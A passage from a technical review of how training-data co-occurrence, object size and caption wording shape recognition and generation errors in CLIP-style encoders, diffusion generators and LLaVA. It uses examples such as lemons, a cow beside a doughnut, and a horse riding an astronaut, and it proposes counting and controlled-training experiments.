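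A low bias score can also mislead, because a model that ignores the picture and always calls lemons yellow would score perfectly on natural colours. Tang and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a network to CLIP to combine its image and text vectors and trained it on questions about photographs. Bias on natural colours fell to 0.37, but on unnatural colours the share of correct answers fell from 43.6 to 21.6 percent, and about 70 percent of answers named a colour that was not in the picture. The network had apparently learned what colour things usually are, so it still relied on association, though of a different kind.

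### Newer encoders

The lemon problem also occurs in OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open encoder larger than the original CLIP. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* with texts such as "a red strawberry and another object". On natural colours, it chose the right colour 11.2 percent of the time and the other object's colour 86.7 percent of the time, for a bias of 0.88. On unnatural colours, it chose the right colour 61.9 percent of the time and the other object's colour 36.1 percent of the time. This encoder seems to bind colours to objects somewhat better than the original CLIP, but a strong association still overrides that ability.

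Fathi and colleagues also turned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, which uses the same text encoder as OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, into a classifier by choosing whichever text helped it best predict the noise added to a picture. On natural colours, it was right 21.2 percent of the time and gave the other object's colour 64 percent of the time. A generator can therefore have the same problem. They conclude that Stable Diffusion 2 binds attributes better than OpenCLIP in every category they tested, but this is too generous for materials and textures, where it was right only 7.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.9 percent for OpenCLIP. Its bias was lower there mainly because so many of its answers named neither object's material.

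A misleading colour can make an encoder mistake one object for another, even without a neighbouring object. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) collected web pictures of fruit in unusual colours, and an older CLIP model's accuracy in naming the fruit fell from 81 to 51 percent. For example, its prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted toward "lemon". The pictures may be unusual in other ways too, but the model is still substituting one object for another, as could happen with a pinkish cow.

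Encoders can learn such associations without captions. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, trained simple classifiers to predict the typical properties of objects from the vectors of various encoders. The classifiers did about as well with vectors from encoders trained only on images as with vectors from language models, even for properties such as what an object is for.

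### Object size and word order

An encoder can also favour one object over another for reasons unrelated to association. To measure this, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, built two datasets with 3D software, which let them control what each picture contained. SimCO has about 85,000 pictures made from 17 simple objects, such as cubes, stars and mugs. ComCO has about 190,000 pictures made from 72 everyday objects, including a cow and a doughnut but no pig. Each picture contains two to five objects, one of them much larger than the rest.

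One test compared each two-object ComCO scene with pictures of single objects to find the closest match. Across eight encoders, the match was the larger object 83 to 97 percent of the time. A similar test compared captions such as "pizza and apple" with captions that name one object, and the match was the first-mentioned object 59 to 71 percent of the time. These figures count only matches to objects that were present, so they measure which object dominates but not how often an encoder confuses an object with something absent.

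In a second test, which comes closer to substitution, Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to name each object from the image vectors. In two-object ComCO scenes, it named the larger object correctly almost every time but the smaller one only 26 to 42 percent of the time. Accuracy on the smaller object was far above chance, given 72 possible names, but the vector often held too little usable information to identify it. A small cow beside a huge doughnut may therefore be hard to recognise regardless of what doughnuts are associated with.

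The effect was weaker in real photographs. In COCO pictures with four objects, the largest object was the closest match 37 to 44 percent of the time, and the smallest was the closest match 11 to 15 percent of the time. Size probably matters because the image encoder divides a picture into patches, and a large object fills more of them. Abbasi and colleagues confirmed that larger objects receive more of the encoder's attention.

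The proposed explanation for the word-order effect is more speculative. People tend to mention large objects first, so contrastive training may pass the image encoder's preference for large objects on to the text encoder as a preference for early words. Consistent with this, two encoders trained only on text did not favour the first object mentioned. If the explanation is right, the word-order effect also comes from regularities in the captions, but these concern object size and word position rather than which concepts are paired. The effect persists in newer encoders. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), adding the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before captions worsened retrieval for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2.

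Object size and word order together can lead an encoder to choose the wrong caption when two captions differ in one object, which is the comparison that interests us. Fathi and colleagues tested this with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 on ComCO scenes. The model chose correctly 99.7 percent of the time when the right caption named the largest object first and the wrong caption replaced that object. Accuracy fell to 76.8 percent when the right caption named the largest object last and the wrong caption replaced a smaller one.

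### Whether scale helps

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public encoders with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of the benchmarks they used, UrbanCars, requires the encoder to classify a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Its pictures are composites that put each type of car on an urban or rural background, next to an urban object or a rural one, such as a cow. This makes it one of the few tests where a neighbouring object could mislead the encoder. The benchmark divides the pictures into eight groups and scores each encoder on the group where it performs worst.

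The correlation between an encoder's size and its accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. It was 0.48 on a test of hair colour where gender could mislead the encoder, and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Within UrbanCars, the correlation was 0.52 when everything in the scene agreed with the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted with it, 0.25 when only the neighbouring object did, and 0.16 when both did. Scale seems to help an encoder use context more than it helps it disregard a misleading neighbouring object.

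Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the encoder changed. Accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average with the larger encoder, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. The changes also varied widely. In one series trained on the same data, accuracy went from 72.8 to 48.8, then 70.0 and 78.4 percent as the encoder grew. It is safer to conclude that size has no dependable effect than that a larger encoder lowers accuracy.

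Models trained on more data tended to do better on UrbanCars (a correlation of 0.41), perhaps because larger datasets contain more unusual combinations. The researchers also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points, based on averages for two datasets of similar size, but those averages come from different kinds of encoder. In at least one comparison between base-size CLIP models with the same patch size, training on the filtered DataComp-1B dataset gave a lower score (61.2 percent) than training on the CommonCrawl dataset (70.8 percent), which the researchers call unfiltered.

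An encoder can also get a low worst-group score while ignoring the surroundings, because if it tends to answer "pickup" for every car, it will do badly on some city group. Nobody counted how often sedans appear with cows in the encoders' training data, so the study measures susceptibility to misleading context without tracing it to co-occurrence.

### A fair test of the cow and the doughnut

Zhao and colleagues reported that CLIP placed a picture of a cow and a doughnut closer to "pig and doughnut" than to "cow and doughnut". The lemon result, on its own, predicts the opposite. "Purple lemon" scored higher because it accounted for an eggplant that the text would otherwise have left out. Here both texts mention the doughnut, so only the cow remains to be accounted for, and "cow" describes it best.

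Concept association bias could still be at work if the doughnut has pink icing, because "pig" accounts for the pink and neither "cow" nor "doughnut" fully does. The error would then come from the association between pigs and pink, regardless of how often pigs appear with doughnuts. A black-and-white cow might make this worse, because *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP does not assign black, white or grey to part of a picture when a brighter colour is present elsewhere. The cow may also have been too small beside the doughnut for CLIP to identify.

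A fair test would start with the margin between two simple captions:

m = similarity to "a photo of a pig" − similarity to "a photo of a cow"

A positive margin means that CLIP prefers the pig. The same cow without the doughnut is the obvious first control, but it isn't enough. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows that a picture moves further from the label of any one object as more objects appear in it. Adding anything at all may therefore weaken CLIP's preference for "cow". The test also needs the cow with other foods of the same size, and it needs a pig in all the same scenes. These invented margins show why:

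| Animal | Alone | With an apple | With a doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Pig | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

The apple halves both margins, which is the general effect of adding an object. Compared with the apple, the doughnut moves both animals 0.02 toward "pig", as an association between pigs and doughnuts would. The pig is needed to tell whether the doughnut pushed the cow toward "pig" or just had a larger general effect than the apple. In this example CLIP still scores "cow" above "pig" for every picture of a cow, so an association can be real but too weak to cause a substitution.

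Testing several foods would be better than testing one, but hot dogs should be excluded because they have their own connection to pigs. To separate the effect of doughnuts from that of the colour pink, the test should include a doughnut with chocolate icing and a pink object that isn't food, such as a ball. If the pink ball shifts the margin and the chocolate doughnut does not, colour is the cause.

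The full captions need testing with the objects in both orders: "a cow and a doughnut" against "a pig and a doughnut", then "a doughnut and a cow" against "a doughnut and a pig". Both captions in each comparison should use the same order, because objects mentioned first have more influence on the encoder's output. A preference for the pig that appears in only one order would depend on the wording.

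One picture cannot settle these questions, because *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) found that flipping a picture vertically or moving its objects changes image-text scores even when the caption still applies. A better test could use, for example, 100 different cows in various positions, each shown once with a doughnut and once with an apple. Suppose CLIP scores "pig" above "cow" for 15 of the cows only when the doughnut is there, and for 3 only when the apple is there. If the choice of food made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

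ComCO's method suits this well because 3D software can replace the doughnut without changing the rest of the scene. Researchers would only have to add a pig. If the doughnut shifted the encoder towards "pig", that would establish an association inside the encoder, which could have come from captions, images or a broader link between farm animals and food. With an OpenCLIP encoder trained on LAION, researchers could also check the result against its training captions, as Qu and Xie did when they compared encoder accuracy with PMI.

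## Counts of concept pairs in training data

Several public CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M, so researchers can check whether the models do worse when two concepts rarely share a caption. *Worse Together*, the 2026 version of Qu and Xie's 2025 paper on word co-occurrence, found that the lower a pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the captions, the less often CLIP recognised an object shown in that pair.

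### Encoder accuracy and PMI

Qu and Xie reduced the words in the captions to their dictionary forms and computed the PMI of word pairs. They added 1 to the pair counts and 10,000 to the single-word counts so that a very rare word, like the alpaca in the earlier example, would not get a very high PMI from a single caption. They then paired objects from ImageNet with a second concept that is easy to picture. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, such as one describing a marksman's rifle with a blueberry muffin perched on it, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev made an image from each caption. Qu and Xie then tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object in each image.

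The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5 percent of images with the highest PMI than for the 5 percent with the lowest. Both figures can be right only if the correlation describes average accuracy over groups of images with similar PMI. Suppose accuracy rises evenly from 70 percent at the bottom of the range to 84 percent at the top. The group averages then lie on a nearly perfect line, but for single images the correlation between PMI and a right answer is only about 0.1, so PMI would explain about 1 percent of the variation in which images CLIP gets wrong. Knowing that cows and doughnuts rarely share a caption would not help much in predicting whether CLIP gets a particular picture of a cow and a doughnut right.

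Another problem is that an image generator may draw rare pairs badly, which would lower CLIP's accuracy on them even if CLIP's own training had no effect. Qu and Xie acknowledge this, and they also edited real photographs to contain pairs with high or low PMI. In that experiment the correlation was 0.75, and accuracy fell by up to 10 percent for low-PMI pairs. Bad drawing is a less likely cause here because the photograph already shows the object that CLIP has to name, although this experiment also relied partly on a diffusion model.

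Both experiments count all wrong names equally, so if CLIP fails to recognise a cow beside a doughnut, its accuracy score is the same whether it answers "pig", "ox" or "bakery". The co-occurrence explanation predicts both that CLIP will miss the cow and that it will instead name something that often appears with doughnuts. Qu and Xie tested only the first prediction. Their images could also be used to test the second, by comparing CLIP's wrong answers with the same PMI values.

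### Pairs that never occurred in training

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They had CLIP models match photographs with captions from COCO and Flickr, and picked out the cases whose combination of objects never occurred in the model's own training data. CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations when searching for pictures, and only slightly worse when searching for captions.

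What did predict success was how often each object had appeared on its own. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in a million training pairs and the other in 100, f_avg is 10,000. The rare object greatly lowers the average, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are the limiting factor in CLIP's performance.

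Two differences in method help reconcile these results. First, Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together. A photograph of a cow, a fence, a bucket, a hat and a tractor can be new in this sense even if every pair in it is common. Between 89 and 98 percent of the pictures in the caption searches were new by this definition, mostly because of background objects. Wiedemer and colleagues name pairwise counts as an open question. Second, their task was easier. CLIP succeeded if the right item was among its top ten, and the wrong captions came from other photographs. These would rarely include a caption about a pig and a doughnut, so CLIP could succeed with a fairly weak preference for "cow".

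Even so, this is evidence against a strong version of the co-occurrence explanation. If CLIP could recognise objects only in familiar combinations, it should have done much worse on the new ones. The most likely reading of both studies is that rare pairings make recognition somewhat less reliable, mainly when the model has to choose between similar alternatives.

### Questions about photographs

Qu and Xie then tested whether the effect also appears in vision-language models. They built a version of LLaVA-1.5 on a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all pairs of concepts in the question and its correct answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the concepts are *wear*, *glasses* and *woman*.

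| Benchmark | Correlation of PMI with accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 0.70 | 15 |
| VQAv2, open questions | 0.62 | 15 |
| VQAv2, yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 4 |

Larger encoders narrowed the gap slightly. It fell from 15.8 points with the smallest of four encoders to 14.0 with the largest on the open questions, and from 16.1 to 15.3 on TextVQA.

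Including the answer in the PMI makes these results hard to interpret. A high value means the correct answer often appears with the words in the question, so a model could guess it without using the image. LLaVA's language model would be good at such guesses because of its training text, whatever data the encoder was trained on. Running the same questions without the images would show how much of the correlation comes from guessing.

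Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA is more likely to answer yes when the concepts in a question have a high PMI, regardless of what the picture shows. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.77 between PMI and the rate of yes answers, but they computed it only for questions where yes was correct. A model that recognised familiar pairs more reliably would produce the same correlation without a bias towards yes. Questions whose correct answer is no would distinguish these explanations, because wrong answers would become more common as PMI rises if the model were biased, and less common if it recognised familiar pairs better. The HalluScope results of Khayatan and colleagues make the bias plausible, although wrongly answering yes is weak evidence of concept substitution.

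### The horse and the astronaut

The best-known case of an image generator replacing a requested picture with a familiar one is "a horse riding an astronaut", for which older generators drew the astronaut on the horse. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested whether the frequency of the ordinary arrangement causes the failure. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training captions are public, and ran a parser over about 1.37 billion of them to extract triads of subject, verb and object, such as dog–chase–ball. The parser found triads in only about a tenth of the captions, because many are fragments like "homes with wrap around porches".

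They chose 769 triads, including reversed ones such as ball–chase–dog, turned each into a prompt and generated one image for each. Five people rated how well the image matched the prompt, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. A regression then estimated how the rating changes with the logarithm of each count:

rating ≈ b₀ + b₁ log₁₀(requested triad + 1) + b₂ log₁₀(reversed triad + 1) + terms for the single words

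The single-word terms measure how often each word appears elsewhere as a subject, verb or object. A coefficient of 0.31 means that having ten times as many captions is associated with a rating 0.31 higher when the other terms are held constant.

| Prompts | Mean rating | Effect of the requested triad's count | Effect of the reversed triad's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse never seen | 0.56 | +0.31 | – |
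| Requested triad never seen | 0.44 | – | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both seen, requested triad more common | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both seen, reverse more common | 0.46 | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The requested triad's own count mattered in every group where it could. When the reverse triad never appeared in the training data and the requested triad appeared more than 100 times, 18 of 26 prompts produced an image that raters on average accepted. This supports the idea that generators do better on content that appears in their training data.

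The second and fourth rows bear on the example of a horse riding an astronaut, because in them a rarer request competes with a more common arrangement. If the common picture displaces the requested one, the request should be harder to fulfill when more captions describe the common picture. Lovering and Pavlick expected the effect to be strongest in these rows, but it was weakest there. They conclude that there is no strong evidence that models fail to draw a horse riding an astronaut because the reverse is so common in training data, although their abstract uses this pair to illustrate the effect of the reversed count.

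They suggest that low ratings for reversed prompts may have left less room for an effect. But those prompts averaged 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the common order, so the ratings could have fallen nearly as far. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect. Plausible ranges for the effect, calculated from the published p-values, are about −0.19 to +0.07 in the second row and about −0.25 to +0.03 in the fourth. The true ranges are probably wider, because the regression treats five ratings of one image as five separate observations. A moderate effect of the reversed triad is therefore still possible.

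Single words had clearer effects. When the requested triad had never occurred, ratings were lower if its subject often appeared as an object elsewhere. Balls are usually chased, thrown or kicked, so a ball chasing anything is hard to draw, whether or not the target is a dog. Similarly, models may fail to draw a horse as a rider because captions nearly always describe horses as ridden, by cowboys and jockeys far more often than by astronauts. This is still an effect of training frequency, but it depends on how often a word appears in a given role, not on how often horses and astronauts appear together.

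Pair counts cannot explain this failure because they do not record who rides whom. The joint count and the PMI of "horse" and "astronaut" are the same for both prompts. The explanation offered for the pig and the glass uses the same kind of count, so it cannot be extended to errors of arrangement unless the counts also record each concept's role.

A few of the failed images come close to substitution. For "a ball chasing a dog", Stable Diffusion drew two dogs, with the second where the ball should be. Of six failures with very rare triads, five showed only the subject or only the object. Of six failures with common triads, all contained the subject and four contained the object, but only two showed the right relation. The others seemed to show a more usual one. Going by these few images, the model leaves out the subject or object when the triad is rare and replaces the verb when both nouns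 are familiar.

The counts are rough. Lovering and Pavlick read 100 captions in which the parser had found a triad, and in 36 of them it should not have found one. For four common triads, a closer search gave between 0.7 and 2.3 times the original count. Errors of that size matter little on a logarithmic scale because the counts range over several powers of ten. The larger limitation is that they tested one model, with one image per prompt. In a later note on the study, Lovering writes that reinforcement learning has apparently helped newer generators with such prompts, but expects the underlying problem to persist in "more muted and non-obvious ways". In 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 put a horse on an astronaut, which is consistent with the improvement Lovering describes.

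### What generators draw when the prompt leaves a choice

The prompt "iced coke" does not name a vessel, so the generator has to choose one. Frequency should matter most in such cases, and Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, found that it does. They trained an image generator on CC12M, a public set of image-caption pairs, and gave it prompts that mention an object without describing it. A second model scored how strongly the generated images showed each possible attribute relative to the alternatives, such as ceramic rather than wooden for a bowl. They then scored the training images in the same way. Across all object-attribute pairs, the correlation between the scores for training and generated images was 0.85. For example, ceramic bowls scored high in both sets of images, and wooden bowls scored low.

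Using the same model to score both sets could inflate this figure, since a model that labels too many objects as ceramic would do so in both. However, human annotators agreed with the model's top choice in more than 90 percent of 1,200 generated images, so shared errors probably account for little of the correlation. Some pairs did not fit the correlation. For example, flying birds were fairly common in the training images, but the generator nearly always drew birds perched.

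However, models can sometimes draw versions of an object that they rarely draw by default. Teotia and colleagues found that widely used generators almost always drew wooden tables and passenger planes when the prompt didn't specify a type, but could draw glass tables and military planes on request. In the reverse case, one large model, LDM3.5L, drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to draw them when the prompt asked for closed wings. A likely cause is that captions seldom mention closed wings, so the model never learned what the words refer to. Rarity in the images cannot explain the failure, because the model draws such birds unprompted.

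This supports the part of the explanation about what replaces the tea cup. Training images are much less useful for predicting whether a generator will omit a cup that the prompt explicitly requests.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, provide the best evidence that counts predict the direction of an association. They used automatic detectors to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images. For words such as "sailor", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with CLIP's tendency to match the word to pictures of women or of men, and with the share of women in the images Stable Diffusion generated for the word. Across 2,261 social categories, a linear fit to the LAION-400M shares explained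 57 to 71 percent of the variation in one CLIP model's associations, depending on the test pictures, and about 64 percent of the variation in Stable Diffusion's images.

These results are about people and come from prompts that leave gender open, so they don't show whether an association can override an explicit request or a clear picture. But they show that co-occurrence in a large web collection can predict which of two options a model favours, which accuracy scores on rare pairs cannot show. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, where two things become associated because each often appears with a third. For example, pigs and doughnuts could be linked through the colour pink, even if they rarely appear in the same picture.

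### When the captions differ from the prompts

Counts can also give the wrong impression of how far a model departs from its data. In *DIMCIM*, the researchers compared generated images with training images directly. Most studies find their training images by searching the captions for a word, and people write captions differently from prompts. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much this matters. They generated images of people in 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A portrait photo of a mechanic", and compared the percentage of women (G) with the percentage in training images whose captions name the occupation (T):

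amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Suppose 25 percent of the training images for "engineer" show women but only 10 percent of the generated ones do. The training images are 25 points from an even split and the generated images are 40, so the amplification is 15 points. The model seems to exaggerate the imbalance in its training data, but captions often state a person's gender, and the prompts deliberately did not. If women are also 10 percent of the engineers in training images whose captions leave gender out, the amplification relative to those images is zero.

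| Training images compared with the generated ones | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| Captions also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

So most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing unlike texts. Part of the drop in the last row is expected because a caption that says "female mechanic" specifies the gender. With captions that didn't mention gender, the figure was 2.05, still far below 12.57.

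For the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke", the relevant training images are those with similar captions, which are a tiny and unusual subset of all images of iced coke. If most images in this subset show a tea cup, a generator that matched its training data would draw a tea cup, however many of the other images show a glass.

### What captions leave out

Seshadri and colleagues also found that captions are more likely to mention what is unusual. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. If women made up 10 of 100 photographed mechanics, captions would state the gender of about 7 of the women and 27 of the men. A count of gendered captions would then put the share of women at about 20 percent, twice the true figure.

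Captions about drinks probably have the same bias. Someone who photographs coke in a glass can write "iced coke", but someone who serves it in a tea cup has a reason to mention the cup. A caption count would then understate how often coke appears in glasses and overstate how often it appears in tea cups, which would make the co-occurrence explanation look weaker than it is. The problem should be smaller for cows and pigs, because people usually have a reason to name both. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that LAION-400M captions mention animals and objects more than traits and emotions, and that CLIP models also recognise animals and objects better. The paper notes that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

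Short captions add to the difficulty. Byun and colleagues found that over 63 percent of the captions they examined contain fewer than three noun phrases, so a doughnut at the edge of a farm scene would often go unmentioned. They also report that objects with different usual backgrounds appear together in captions less often than objects with similar ones, and they attribute some image generator failures to this rarity. But a fish and a camel would be hard to combine even if many captions mentioned both, because their usual backgrounds, water and sand, conflict. The difference in background may therefore cause both the low count and the failure.

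They measure co-occurrence by dividing the number of captions with both objects by the number with at least one. On the invented counts used earlier, this measure ranks pigs and doughnuts (0.27 percent) above cows and doughnuts (0.17 percent), as PMI does.

### Closed systems

None of these studies could count concept pairs in the training data of GPT-4o or DALL-E 3, the models in which Zhao and colleagues observed the pig. Public data may be a fair substitute. When Qu and Xie built LLaVA on OpenAI's original CLIP, PMI computed from LAION-400M correlated with accuracy at 0.76 on TextVQA and 0.73 on the open questions of VQAv2, similar to the results for the encoder trained on LAION. Qu and Xie suggest that roughly the same pairs are rare or common across large web collections.

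If counts from a collection that a model was not trained on predict its errors as well as counts from its own training data, the counts may partly reflect how hard the questions are. Unusual combinations could be difficult for any model, and perhaps for people. Two collections with similar counts on average over thousands of pairs may still differ on a single pair, such as pigs and doughnuts, where a few hundred copies of one cartoon or greeting card could account for the difference.

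### A count for the cow, the pig and the doughnut

Nobody seems to have published a count of cows, pigs and doughnuts in any training collection. Zhao and colleagues cite only the tea cup paper for their sentence about the pig, and that paper has no such count either. Counting would take little computation compared with training a model, and LAION-400M would be a good collection to count first.

The first step is to search for captions that mention both concepts. The search needs to include "donut", "piglet", "hog", "cattle" and "calf", and leave out guinea pigs and doughnut-shaped pool floats. *The Neglected Tails in Vision Language Models* (2024) used language models to find such synonyms when counting single concepts. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) looked for explicit relations between objects, counting phrases like "next to" and "beside" in LAION-2B.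 The search for concept pairs should not require such phrases, because models also learn an association from captions such as "pig donut sticker".

The second step is to look at the images. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger found it in the picture. This removes false matches but misses anything the caption leaves out. A better count would include three figures: captions that name both concepts, images that show both, and images of either animal whose captions mention a doughnut. The last follows the method of Girrbach and colleagues. Some images are no longer available because LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7 percent of the collection in 2022. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) describes 128 million image-text pairs already annotated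 with the concepts they contain, which could serve as a check.

Two ratios then summarise each set of counts:

R = N(pig and doughnut) / N(cow and doughnut)

K = R / [N(pig) / N(cow)]

R is the prior odds of a pig, given a doughnut, and K is the factor by which the doughnut changes the odds. In the invented collection, R was 0.8 and K was 2.

| | K above 1 | K below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R above 1 | The doughnut favours the pig, and a pig is the likelier animal. Co-occurrence could tip an unclear picture. | A pig is likelier only because pigs are more common overall. The doughnut is not the cause. |
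| R below 1 | The doughnut favours the pig, but a cow is still likelier. The error requires a model that neglects how common cows are. | Direct co-occurrence cannot explain the pig. An indirect link, such as the colour pink, still could. |

The counts may be small. With 8 pigs and 10 cows, R could easily be above or below 1 by chance. A split at least as uneven as 30 pigs and 10 cows would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, provided the images are independent and not copies of the same few pictures.

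Even a clear result in the top left corner would show only that the explanation is possible for this one case. The general claim needs many cases, each with a neighbour A, an animal or object B that is in the picture, and a rival C that resembles it. An open encoder trained on the counted data would label each picture, and a regression would then predict its preference:

log odds of C over B = β₀ + β₁ log[N(A, C) / N(A, B)] + β₂ log[N(C) / N(B)] + β₃ × similarity(B, C)

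If β₁ is clearly above zero, the neighbour's co-occurrence with the rival predicts the replacement after accounting for how common the two rivals are and how much they look alike. If β₁ is close to zero and β₃ is large, the models are mostly confusing things that look alike, and co-occurrence does not explain the error with the cow and the doughnut.

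## Experiments that change the training data

A regression on caption counts can adjust for how common two animals are and how alike they look, but not for unmeasured causes, such as how visible a drink is in its container. When researchers choose the pairings themselves, these causes no longer influence which pairs are common, so if the errors change with the pairings, the pairings are the cause.

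For the pig, suppose a training set shows 300 pigs and 100 cows beside doughnuts. Researchers could replace 100 of those pigs with cows, and replace 100 cows with pigs in pictures without doughnuts. Each animal would then appear beside a doughnut 200 times, and the total numbers of pigs, cows and doughnuts would stay the same. They would train one model on each version and show both models the same new pictures of cows beside doughnuts:

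effect = P("pig" | original training set) − P("pig" | balanced training set)

A clearly positive effect would mean that the pairing causes the substitution. Nobody seems to have equalised two pair counts in this way and seen a specific substitution disappear. Work described as causal often changes something other than the training data. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) and *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) attribute hallucinations to co-occurrence in the training data, but the first tests finished models and the second alters the model's design. The experiments that do alter training data either withhold pairings from small image generators or further train finished vision-language models.

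### Image generators trained on chosen pairings

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained diffusion models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions that named both icons and their order. They varied two properties of the training set:

completeness of a position = icons seen in that position / all icons

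balance of an icon = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of the icon's appearances that are at the top. An icon has a balance of 1 if half of its appearances are at the top, and 0.47 if 90% are.

The models then had to draw arrangements they had never seen. When every icon had appeared equally often in both positions, they drew all the new arrangements correctly, even though their training sets covered less of the possible arrangements than some sets that led to failure. When some icons had never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100 percent, and with few icons it stayed below 50 percent.

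Photographs of 15 everyday objects placed side by side were harder. Three training sets showed every object on both sides and covered a similar share of the possible arrangements. Among these sets, accuracy on new arrangements rose with balance, from 10 percent at 0.73 to 29 percent at 0.88 and 49 percent at 1. The trend was not perfect, because three other sets scored 19 to 26 percent, more than the set with a balance of 0.73, even though some of their objects never appeared on one side.

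These experiments show that the make-up of the training data can cause failures, but Chang and colleagues varied where each object appeared, not which objects appeared together. Their results are therefore more relevant to the failure to draw a horse riding an astronaut than to the pig example. They support Lovering and Pavlick's finding that models have trouble drawing an object in a role its word rarely has.

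Some of the errors on photographs were substitutions. Of the images that Chang and colleagues sorted by type of error, 35 percent contained at least one wrong object, and 42 percent showed the right objects in the wrong order. If co-occurrence caused the substitutions, the wrong object should usually be one that often appears in the training data with the other object in the caption. Chang and colleagues do not report whether the errors followed this pattern.

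Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, withheld combinations of properties, such as a colour and a shape, from training. With the total number of images fixed, accuracy on the withheld combinations rose when the training set contained more distinct combinations. Adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. When each shape appeared in two colours on average in training, the models drew about 40 percent of the withheld combinations correctly. With four colours they drew between 59 and 100 percent correctly, and with six or more, 100 percent.

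The withheld combinations never appeared in any of these training sets, so their rarity cannot explain why accuracy varied. Accuracy depended on how varied the other combinations were. By analogy, a generator trained on images of coke in glasses, cans, bottles and paper cups might be able to draw coke in a tea cup, while one trained on images of coke only in glasses might not, even though the count of coke in tea cups is zero for both.

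One result looks a lot like substitution. When the training set contained a quarter of the combinations of position and shape, the models got the position right for 98 percent of the withheld combinations but the shape right for only 13 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four shapes. The models may have been drawing shapes they had seen in that position, although malformed shapes could also lower the score. When the training set contained three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on shape was 100 percent. The larger set also had more images, but the colour experiments suggest that the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of images.

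Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural images. They used simple shapes on small canvases, and each property had its own input, so the models did not have to interpret a sentence. The training method may matter too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compared four kinds of generator on combinations withheld from training and stresses the importance of continuous training objectives rather than ones that predict discrete image tokens.

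*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* is closer to the tea cup case because its scenes contain two objects. In one experiment, small diffusion models learned to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. The researchers withheld up to 80 of the 100 colour pairs but kept every colour for each shape. Accuracy on withheld pairs fell as they withheld more. When half of the pairs were withheld, the wrong colours tended to resemble the right ones. Purple, for example, shifted towards red and blue. The remaining pairs were all equally common, so pair counts can explain little of why the models drew one wrong colour rather than another. Resemblance alone can evidently determine what replaces a concept, and it may have done so when a pig replaced a cow.

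In another experiment, the most common sphere colour appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest. The models still drew more than 90 percent of the colour pairs correctly, so they cannot often have replaced rare colours with common ones. However, cube colours remained evenly distributed and presumably did not depend on the sphere's colour, in which case the PMI of every colour pair was about zero. The experiment varied how common the colours were, but not how strongly they were associated. Differences in frequency can also be far larger than 7.5 to 1 in web data.

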